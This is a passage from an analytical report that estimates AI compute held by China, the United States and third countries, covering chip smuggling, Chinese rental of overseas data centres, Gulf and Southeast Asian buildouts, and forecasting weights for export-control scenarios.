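Random inspections would improve the estimates most, because they would replace the guess about how much smuggling is detected with a measurement. Inspectors now mostly visit companies they already suspect, so the results cannot be applied to other companies.

A rough calculation shows how much a random sample could do. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, or 3.8 million of 21 million H100e. If smugglers diverted nearly all of their chips from sales to those countries, the share that has gone missing is

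660,000 ÷ (3,800,000 + 660,000) ≈ 15%

The share would be 7% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 30% at the high end. By checking 500 servers at random, inspectors could measure a share of 15% to within about three percentage points, which would narrow the estimate to roughly 520,000 to 830,000 H100e. In practice they would need a larger sample, because missing servers tend to come from a few buyers. They would also have to find out whether a missing server was in China or had been moved elsewhere.

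Location checks could provide similar data continuously. CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS require regular proof for some export licences. These checks would identify individual chips and the exporters who sold them, but would reveal less about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved. CNAS also recommends that exporters notify BIS when controlled chips change owners, and that Congress reward whistleblowers.

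A cheaper step would be to repeat the customs comparison for Thailand, Singapore, Vietnam and other countries that buy many servers.

### Smuggling in 2026

Enforcement has increased. Besides the American and Taiwanese prosecutions, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers worth $12.9 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June (The Standard, *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*) and intercepted a shipment of servers worth $12.2 million in October (Associated Press, 2026, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*). Malaysia is also working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Congress has given BIS an extra $44 million, and the administration has asked for enough staff to double the export control workforce.

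The seizures total about 1,400 H100e, roughly one day of the flow that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Closing a large scheme has more effect. If the Supermicro operation carried 106,000 of the 660,000 H100e, ending it cut the supply by about a sixth, at least until its customers found other dealers.

Counting new cases will not show for some time whether smuggling has fallen. Investigations often take years, so arrests made in 2026 mostly concern chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and cases that prosecutors know about now may not become public until 2028 or later. The detection rate is therefore lower for recent smuggling than for the whole period. Applying the same 25% detection rate to public cases of smuggling that took place in 2026 would show a sharp decline even if the amount of smuggling had not changed.

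Licences for H200s gave Chinese companies a legal alternative to smuggled chips for part of the year, until Nvidia's halt in November. The new limits on renting chips abroad could push more buyers towards smuggling. WireScreen found that dealers were still openly advertising restricted chips in November.

Rental prices might give an earlier signal than court cases. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that smuggled chips were plentiful at the time. A large rise in Chinese rental prices relative to American ones would be evidence that enforcement was working, although the end of lawful H200 sales could also cause such a rise.

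The only recent estimate of the total, published by Nanos and colleagues in December 2026, is equivalent to roughly 1 to 1.3 million H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025 leaves 340,000 to 640,000 H100e for 2026, compared with 480,000 in 2025, which does not suggest a collapse in smuggling. The result of this subtraction is very uncertain because the two estimates use different methods. A forecaster could reasonably use 240,000 to 640,000 H100e for 2026, where the low end applies if enforcement halved the flow from 2025.

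## Estimating the compute Chinese firms rent abroad

A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending code and data over a network and downloading the finished model. Renting also gives Chinese firms access to Blackwells, which they cannot lawfully buy. According to King, American licences for H200s reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, but in May 2026 no such cap applied to renting H200s or Blackwells.

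Latency, the delay in sending data between China and an overseas data centre, is probably not a serious obstacle to large training runs on rented chips, though it is why ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can do them. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more than latency. Rented chips are also spread across many sites with different owners, so no Chinese firm could combine them all for one run.

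Renting compute was largely lawful until November 2026 because BIS did not treat it as an export. Chinese firms could even rent it inside the United States. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal.

The law was less clear when an overseas company bought chips for one Chinese customer. Rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

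### The bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e

King's upper bound starts with the chips sold worldwide and removes those that Chinese customers could not have rented:

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services | 16 million |
| After removing what American frontier developers use at cloud companies | 11 million |
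| After adjusting for Nvidia's "other" customers | 9 million |

King attributes the 16 million to cloud companies headquartered in the United States. But the figure includes an "other" category, which covers every Nvidia customer apart from the largest cloud companies, xAI, and CoreWeave. Some of these customers are not American. Some do not rent out chips, but the last step appears to remove those.

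Separate estimates support the 5 million that King subtracts for American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025, or about 4.5 million together. King's figure should be somewhat higher because it includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, to allow three to six months for testing new chips.

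The 9 million figure is only a ceiling because the calculation does not subtract chips used for other purposes. Google and Microsoft run their own products on some of these chips, and cloud companies rent others to banks, start-ups, governments and universities. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million H100e would be 11% of the ceiling, and King's lower bound of 670,000 would be 7%.

The lower bound, the sum of reported rentals, is better supported. However, it is not a strict minimum, because it may include chips that had not yet arrived. King's discussion of Malaysia covers planned rentals as well as current ones.

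### An estimate from reported contracts

A forecaster can check the lower bound by converting individual contracts into H100e. Three of them have published quantities:

| Customer and supplier | Reported quantity | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, from Aolani in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 83,000 |
| Tencent, from a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
| Alibaba, from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia | 615 to 1,055 systems | 102,000 to 175,000 |
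| Total | | 219,000 to 292,000 |

The ByteDance figure comes from 500 of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which hold 72 chips each, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes. At 2.3 H100e per chip this gives

500 × 72 × 2.3 ≈ 83,000 H100e

Estimating Alibaba's figure requires more inference. Megaspeed's internal records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both under an agreement with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed's imported GB300s cost about $45,000 each, so $3.45 million would buy about 77 chips, which suggests that each system is probably a 72-chip rack. The low end of the range assumes that the 615 systems include the 440, and the high end assumes that the 440 are additional.

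The matching prices also suggest that Alibaba's deposit covered the full cost of the hardware. If so, the arrangement was economically close to a purchase, although Megaspeed kept the chips. Reuters has also reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia. At the same price per system, that would pay for about 200,000 H100e.

These three contracts come to between a third and just under half of King's lower bound. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor probably makes up much of the difference. The size of that cluster is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's simulation, which also covers Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The simulation then applies a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. If ChinaTalk and King started from similar reports, ChinaTalk's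 median implies that about a third of rented compute has gone unreported.

Contracts often cover far more chips than are operating. When ByteDance's $2.5 billion project became public in March 2026, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is 4% of the planned value, or roughly 3,300 H100e. Adding all 83,000 H100e to a count for the end of 2025 would include chips that had not been installed.

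### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and sells the computing capacity. It was formerly part of the Chinese gaming business 7Road and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as the company's primary customer.

Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Thairath Online puts this at around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. If exactly half were Blackwells and the rest were H100s or H200s, the total is

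68,000 × 2.3 + 68,000 × 1 ≈ 224,000 H100e

That is a third of King's lower bound, but it is unclear how many of the chips were running. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that this count was 50,000 lower than the number imported. That puts Nvidia's count at about 86,000, but it does not mean that anyone saw that many chips on site.

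Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia said it also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number in storage matched the number unaccounted for. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

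Each chip belongs in only one part of a count. A chip running for Alibaba in Malaysia is rented compute, one that reached China is smuggled compute, and one in a warehouse contributes nothing until somebody installs it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate assumes on average that half of the 50,000 missing chips, or about 56,000 H100e, are in China. A forecaster who uses that estimate has to subtract them here:

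224,000 − 56,000 = 168,000 H100e

On these assumptions, this is the most Megaspeed could have been renting out at the end of 2025. Power supply gives a lower figure. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. At the 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100e typical of American data centres, that site could run 46,000 to 57,000 H100e. A range of 50,000 to 170,000 H100e for the whole company is therefore reasonable.

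Megaspeed's contracts would give a much higher figure. The internal records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. At $45,000 a chip, that would buy about 680,000 H100e, three times what the company imported. But the records include customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, so some deals may appear more than once. They do not identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

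A company like Megaspeed is difficult to cut off when other firms assemble and sell the servers. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s (about 40,000 H100e) that November. One of its suppliers was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the American blacklist.

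Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials are also checking whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported any chips. Either inquiry could show how much of the 224,000 H100e was available to rent.

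### Existing contracts after the November rule

All three contracts in the table far exceed the new rule's threshold of about 758 H100e, and even Tencent's is 45 times the threshold. ByteDance plans to use the chips at Aolani's site for AI research and development, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, so it could not easily use the exemption for recommender systems there.

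The rule's effect on chips already in service is still largely unknown because operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Many of the agreements run well past that date. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers to use much of Southeast Asia's new capacity, which they have reserved for five to seven years. Operators may also rearrange their sites to stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

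The rule is not the only thing that has held back new capacity. Three days before BIS released the rule, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. Nvidia has said it does not plan to sell to Aivres, which was also due to supply Aolani. The rest of ByteDance's cluster may therefore need a new supplier as well as a licence.

On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Apex, Megaspeed and five other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse it by default. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing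 and says the company never diverted chips in violation of American rules. The listing stops Megaspeed from growing but does not directly stop it from using the chips it already has.

The rule may help forecasters most by producing better data. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. If BIS published totals from this information, they could replace both of King's bounds.

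### How to weight rented compute

Because other governments can cut off rented compute, a model should give it a separate weight, w:

China's usable compute = compute in China + w × rented compute

A simple rule is to set w to 1 in normal times and to 0 in a crisis. With 1.86 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million for rentals and a world total of 21 million, the rule gives

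| | Normal times (w = 1) | Crisis (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.89 million (13.8%) | 1.86 million (8.9%) |
| Rest of the world | 18.11 million (86.2%) | 19.14 million (91.1%) |

In the crisis, China loses 36% of its compute, while everyone else's grows by less than 6%. If China's own stock doubled each year, it would need about eight months to make up the loss. The loss is larger for training, because most rented chips are recent Nvidia models, while Huawei's chips deliver only about half their rated speed. Counting Huawei's 700,000 H100-equivalents as half that number raises the loss from 36% to 41%.

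The weight should apply only to future work. Chinese firms would keep the models already trained on rented chips and what they had learned from experiments, so an estimate that also removed past progress would exaggerate the damage.

A forecaster should run the two cases separately and weight the results by the probability of each case. Setting w to the probability that access continues would average the compute instead. With a 30% chance of a crisis, w would be 0.7 and China would have 2.58 million H100e, an amount it has in neither case. Because takeoff models contain feedback, running one on average compute does not give the average result.

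Setting the crisis weight to zero is a simplification, because Washington's main threat against a Malaysian company that already owns its chips is to withhold new chips and parts. If operators accepted that loss and kept serving Chinese firms, w would stay close to 1, but rented compute would stop growing. With the world's stock growing 3.3-fold a year, the rented share would fall from 4.9% to 1.5% of world compute in twelve months.

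## Assigning compute in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India

At the end of 2025, about 3.8 million H100e, or 18% of the world's AI compute, was outside the United States and China. That was twice as much as China had within its borders. Some of it is in Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose governments work closely with the United States. The Gulf states, Southeast Asia and India are harder to assign because they buy American chips, trade heavily with China and plan to build much more compute.

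Published figures for these countries mix chips that are running, chips that the US government has approved and power that companies have announced. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, aims for 6 gigawatts (GW) of data centres by 2034, according to Semafor. The US approval it received in November 2025 covers about 80,000 H100e, enough to fill roughly 64 megawatts (MW), or about 1% of that target.

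Total data-centre power is a poor substitute for a chip count. IDCA's *Global Data Center Report* (2026) puts the US share of the world's data-centre power at 43%. The US share of AI compute is much higher, at 72%, because most data centres elsewhere do ordinary computing.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's main AI project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned capacity of 5 GW, with 1 GW in the first phase. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI is to use the first phase, known as Stargate UAE.

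Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists no compute running at the site. It projects 200 MW and 253,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026, then 1 GW and 2.02 million by January 2028. Its latest satellite image is a year old, and it bases the December date partly on progress at a similar building in Ajman that ran more than a year late. A count for the end of 2026 should therefore list the site as zero until someone confirms that it is running.

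Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips. If so, Stargate UAE is Emirati by location and by ownership but American by use.

Licences may hold the campus back more than construction does. In U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the decision to 19 November 2025. At 2.3 H100e per chip, G42's share is

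35,000 × 2.3 ≈ 80,000 H100e

or about a third of what the first 200 MW needs. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 leading chips a year. That would nearly fill the first 200 MW. The other 800 MW would take about 240,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, judging by Humain's plan to run 21,000 of them on 70 MW. At 100,000 a year they would take almost two and a half years to arrive, so the site would fill up in 2029 rather than January 2028 unless Washington allowed more.

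Microsoft has licences of its own. Those from September 2025 cover the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, a chip from 2020, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. Earlier ones covered about 21,500, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs on their way to the UAE* reports. An A100 counts as 0.315 H100e, so together they allow

(60,400 + 21,500) × 0.315 ≈ 26,000 H100e

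Fortune (2025) reported the larger figure as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", including GB300s. Counting them all as GB300s would put these licences at 139,000 H100e, about seven times the true amount.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for the chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. DW cites research that dates the break with China to 2023. G42 must also run the chips under a set of security and compliance rules that follows BIS guidelines, which G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

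### Saudi Arabia

Humain has chips in service, but nobody has published a full count. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's customers are using Nvidia B300s and AMD MI355Xs. The only firm number comes from Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*, which reports that Humain took delivery of 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators for a site with a target of 200 MW in 2026. Even if each is equivalent to half an H100, they add only about 500 H100e.

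Construction has lagged behind the announcements. In August 2025, Humain planned to open data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each (Bloomberg, *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026*, 2025). In October 2026, it was still looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW facility in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Work on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea had begun by the start of September (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026).

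Loans are a better guide to how much compute will exist soon. In November 2026 a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for about 25 MW of chips and $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The chips would provide about 25,000 H100e, while the grid connections would add no compute until someone buys chips to use them.

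The users will be partly American. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 of 84 new megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. The plan has two stages, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026):

| Stage | Chips | User | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 MW, from late 2026 | 6,000 B300s | Not stated | 14,000 |
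| 50 MW, target June 2027 | 15,000 Rubins | US customer | 110,000 |
| 20 MW, target July or August 2027 | 6,000 Rubins | Humain's cloud | 44,000 |

The Rubin rows assume 2,200 H100e per megawatt, which is what Epoch AI's projection implies for the later buildings in Abu Dhabi. The total is about 170,000 H100e, twice the amount approved for Humain in November 2025, so the plan needs further licences, and the Rubin contracts are not final.

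Larger announcements overlap, so their totals can't simply be added together. Humain has spoken of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but some would go to the United States. Amazon (2025) announced plans with Humain for up to 150,000 accelerators, including Amazon's own chips. AMD, Cisco and Humain aim for 1 GW by 2030, with up to 250 MW from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

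Saudi Arabia has kept closer ties with China than the UAE has. It has defence-technology agreements with China, and its oil company Aramco openly uses DeepSeek's models (Fortune, 2025). But Humain is trying to stay on good terms with the US government. An observer told Fortune (2026) that Saudi Arabia is not yet in group A:5, the US list of close export-control partners, and that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a "G42-style arrangement".

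### The war in Iran

The war that began in February 2026 made Gulf data centres military targets. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Egypt Independent reports attacks by Iran or the United States on at least five data centres, and a second strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target.

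Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) rated the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high but forecast that a long war would do little to slow the world's compute buildout. American data centres have their own natural gas, and makers of AI chips earn enough to outbid other users of scarce energy and helium. According to the article, losing Gulf investment in AI companies was likely to matter more than losing Gulf data centres.

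Later news fits that assessment fairly well. The Straits Times reports that the UAE is likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country, and is considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase is going ahead with added protection. Spreading out the later phases would make it harder for one attack to destroy everything. It will probably also delay those phases, though G42 says the work is on schedule.

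OpenAI has stayed in Abu Dhabi while pulling back from other foreign Stargate sites, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks did not deter investment. The new Saudi contracts support this, but signing a contract costs far less than filling a data centre with chips. Money does seem tighter, as Fortune reports that Humain is seeking outside investors while the Saudi government restrains its spending.

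### Malaysia and Singapore

Chinese use of AI compute is far greater in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, than in the Gulf. The research firm DC Byte counted roughly 5.8 GW of data-centre capacity in Johor in 2025, most of it not yet built. The main known groups of AI chips in Malaysia are Oracle's cluster for ByteDance, Aolani's site (most of which was not yet running in March 2026) and Megaspeed's data centres. These chips count as Malaysian by location, but their owners are American, Malaysian and Singaporean, and their users are mostly Chinese.

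American cloud companies have also invested in Malaysia to serve their own customers. In 2023 and 2024 Amazon announced $6.2 billion, Oracle $6.5 billion, Microsoft $2.2 billion and Google $2 billion. These sums cover land, buildings and ordinary servers, so they cannot be converted into H100e.

The owner of a building also matters, because it controls electricity and access. DayOne, one of Johor's largest landlords, began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. Megaspeed owned its chips but lost its Malaysian site because of a decision by its landlord.

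Singapore has little room to grow. Its government put data-centre capacity at about 1.4 GW in 2024 and offered at least 300 MW more. A forecaster who assigned chips by billing location would greatly overstate Singapore's compute. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore in the fiscal year to January 2025 because it billed customers there, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue.

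The United States set few terms for Malaysia before the November 2026 rule. Malaysia has required its own permit for exporting or re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, but this requirement does not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips inside Malaysia.

### Indonesia and Thailand

The best-documented case in Indonesia is small. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwells for a data centre in Jakarta, and that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, would use them. These chips amount to about 5,300 H100e. Some of Megaspeed's chips are also in Indonesia.

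Thailand has attracted investment from both the American and Chinese blocs. Amazon has announced $5 billion for data centres there over 15 years, and Google has announced $1 billion. In January 2025 the Thai government approved a $3.8 billion data-hosting project for TikTok. Without a licence, TikTok's Chinese parent could lawfully put only slower chips there, so the project's value is a poor guide to its AI compute.

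For both countries, a forecaster can do little more than count the known deals and allow a wide margin of error. The reports that American cloud companies must now file under the November rule should eventually give BIS a much better figure.

### India

India has few AI chips for its size but some of the largest plans to add more. The government's IndiaAI Mission said in 2025 that it had secured more than 38,000 AI chips, which private companies own and rent to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. If the average chip equals one H100, that is about 38,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. Companies have additional chips outside the programme.

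The larger projects are mostly announcements:

| Company | Announcement | Owner and likely user |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, with Adani and Airtel (October 2025) | American owner and user |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years (December 2025) | American owner, mixed users |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030 for all its Indian businesses (December 2025) | American owner, mixed users |
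| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years, with over 120 MW at Jamnagar due in the second half of 2026 (February 2026) | Indian owner, mixed users |

The 120 MW at Jamnagar would power about 150,000 H100e if Reliance used all of it for chips as efficient as those planned for the first buildings in Abu Dhabi. But Reliance gave a figure only for power, and a new building can have power long before its chips are installed.

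India's terms are easier than those for the Gulf. The Commerce Department moved India into group A:5 in 2018, and India is not among the five countries that the November rule added. An Indian company with no Chinese parent therefore seems to need no country-based licence for leading chips. India also restricts Chinese investment and banned TikTok in 2020, so Chinese firms are unlikely to rent much compute there. Most Indian compute can go in the American bloc if compute is assigned by what Washington could keep from China.

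### Washington's and Beijing's means of influence

Washington's strongest means of influence is the next shipment, because a country's share of world compute shrinks quickly once it stops receiving new chips.

Withholding spare parts works more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. If each one required a replacement, the failure rate would be

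220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

A host cut off from parts could run most of its chips for several years, though Nvidia could make that harder by ending software support.

American ownership gives Washington more immediate control, because Microsoft or Oracle must obey an American order to drop a customer. Washington can also exert influence through shareholders such as Microsoft, whose $1.5 billion stake in G42 came with a board seat.

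China is a major trading partner of all these countries and can offer them investment, customers for their data centres and cheap electrical equipment. Chinese manufacturers supply the panels and batteries for a solar plant in Abu Dhabi that is meant to deliver 1 GW around the clock. Such equipment matters because Gulf power is not especially cheap. It cost about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour before the war, according to The Next Web, well below prices in much of Europe, but Epoch AI cites research showing that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

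Security concerns can push Gulf governments toward Washington or away from it. They aligned with the United States for protection, but CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that they are now asking whether that alignment made them targets.

### Calculating an expected and a worst case

A forecaster can assign a country's compute by dividing it into groups of chips that share an owner and a user. Each group gets a probability p that the user will lose access during the period of the forecast. Then

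expected compute = sum over groups of (H100e × (1 − p))

For the UAE, suppose that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running in early 2027 and that Microsoft has used its licences in full. American users could lose access through an attack or because the host government takes the chips away. The two risks combine as

p = 1 − (1 − risk of attack) × (1 − risk of withdrawal by the host)

With an assumed 8% risk of a disabling attack over two years, and a risk of withdrawal of 8% for chips that G42 owns and 2% for those that Microsoft owns, p comes to about 15% and 10%:

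| Group | Owner | User | H100e | p | Expected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 253,000 | 15% | 215,000 |
| Microsoft's licensed chips | Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers | 26,000 | 10% | 23,000 |
| Total | | | 279,000 | | 238,000 |

Emirati entities own 91% of this compute, but American entities use nearly all of it. The risk percentages are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve them.

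In the worst case for American users the figure is zero, because one war or government decision could affect every site in the country at once. Multiplying the two values of p would therefore understate the chance of losing both groups. For the same reason, a takeoff model should run the expected and worst cases separately, as with rented compute.

The gap between the blocs would narrow more if the UAE changed sides and lent G42's chips to Chinese developers. China had about 1.86 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025 and has added roughly 1.4 to 2.1 million since, so G42's chips would raise China's total by 6% to 8%.

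The loss would hardly affect the American bloc. The world's stock should reach about 69 million H100e by the end of 2026 if it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) independently reports that about 12 million H100e at large sites made up 27% of deployed compute in July. That implies a total of 44 million, which is roughly consistent with the projection. The 279,000 H100e in the UAE would be 0.4% of the year-end total. At the same growth rate, even the full gigawatt would be under 1% of the world's stock in January 2028.

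### Whether strict limits push hosts towards China

Opponents of strict limits argue that countries that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's and then build on Chinese software for years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this case against the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025. Supporters of strict limits reply that chips sold freely abroad end up serving Chinese developers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) takes a related position, arguing for building compute in democracies. SemiAnalysis takes a middle view, expecting the Gulf deals to tie the two Gulf countries involved to American technology if Washington enforces tight security.

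The first argument depends on Huawei having chips to export, and the evidence so far suggests it has few to spare. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascends, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have come to about 2,400 H100e, compared with 83,000 planned at Aolani's site alone. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered low thousands of its older 910Bs to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale. Any buyer would also face a legal risk, because BIS has warned that using Ascends can break American export rules.

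Huawei's offers abroad are small because it makes too few chips. Its entire output for 2026, about 880,000 H100e, would fill less than half of Stargate UAE at its full size. Every exported Ascend is also one fewer for Chinese developers, who are so short of compute that they rent it abroad and buy smuggled chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascends that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. His production estimate was far too low, but Huawei's small offers abroad fit his prediction about deliveries.

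The UAE gave up AI ties with China to get American chips at a time when Huawei could offer no comparable supply. Its choice is also evidence against the idea that conditions on chip exports drive host countries away. The bargain could weaken if Huawei's output grows several-fold by the end of the decade, or if Washington accepts the concessions and then delays the licences.

Chinese companies can also gain influence without exporting chips. For example, Aramco can run DeepSeek's models on American hardware. A country may therefore depend on the United States for compute and on China for software, a possibility that the argument about Huawei's chips does not cover.

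There is moderate support for the opposing claim that limits keep chips out of Chinese use. Chinese firms rented heavily in Malaysia, where buyers needed no country-based licence until November 2026. No comparable rental is known in the UAE, where buyers already needed a licence. But the difference may also be because the UAE has had few chips to rent out, while Malaysia is closer to China and offered power quickly. The first year of the November rule will be a better test. If Chinese use in Johor falls and Huawei sells little there, the case for strict limits will be much stronger.

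### How far these countries could move the bloc shares by 2030

The Gulf's plans for 2030 are large in absolute terms. SemiAnalysis forecast more than 6 GW of operating data centres in the Middle East by then, though it did so before the war. Soliman puts planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 GW. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. That is an average of 108 GW, so the Gulf's share would be

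6 ÷ 108 ≈ 6% to 10 ÷ 108 ≈ 9%

The share of AI compute could be higher, because these sites specialise in AI, or much lower if they stay half empty. According to an Epoch AI article on the war, the Gulf would probably never have hosted more than about 10% of AI data centres. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus alone could need power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

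Opposition to data centres in the United States could push more compute abroad. AGSI cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. This would probably benefit India as well as the Gulf, with less danger from war in India.

The share that these countries host matters less to the gap between the blocs than who uses the chips. Holding China's own share at 10%, three illustrative cases for 2030 are:

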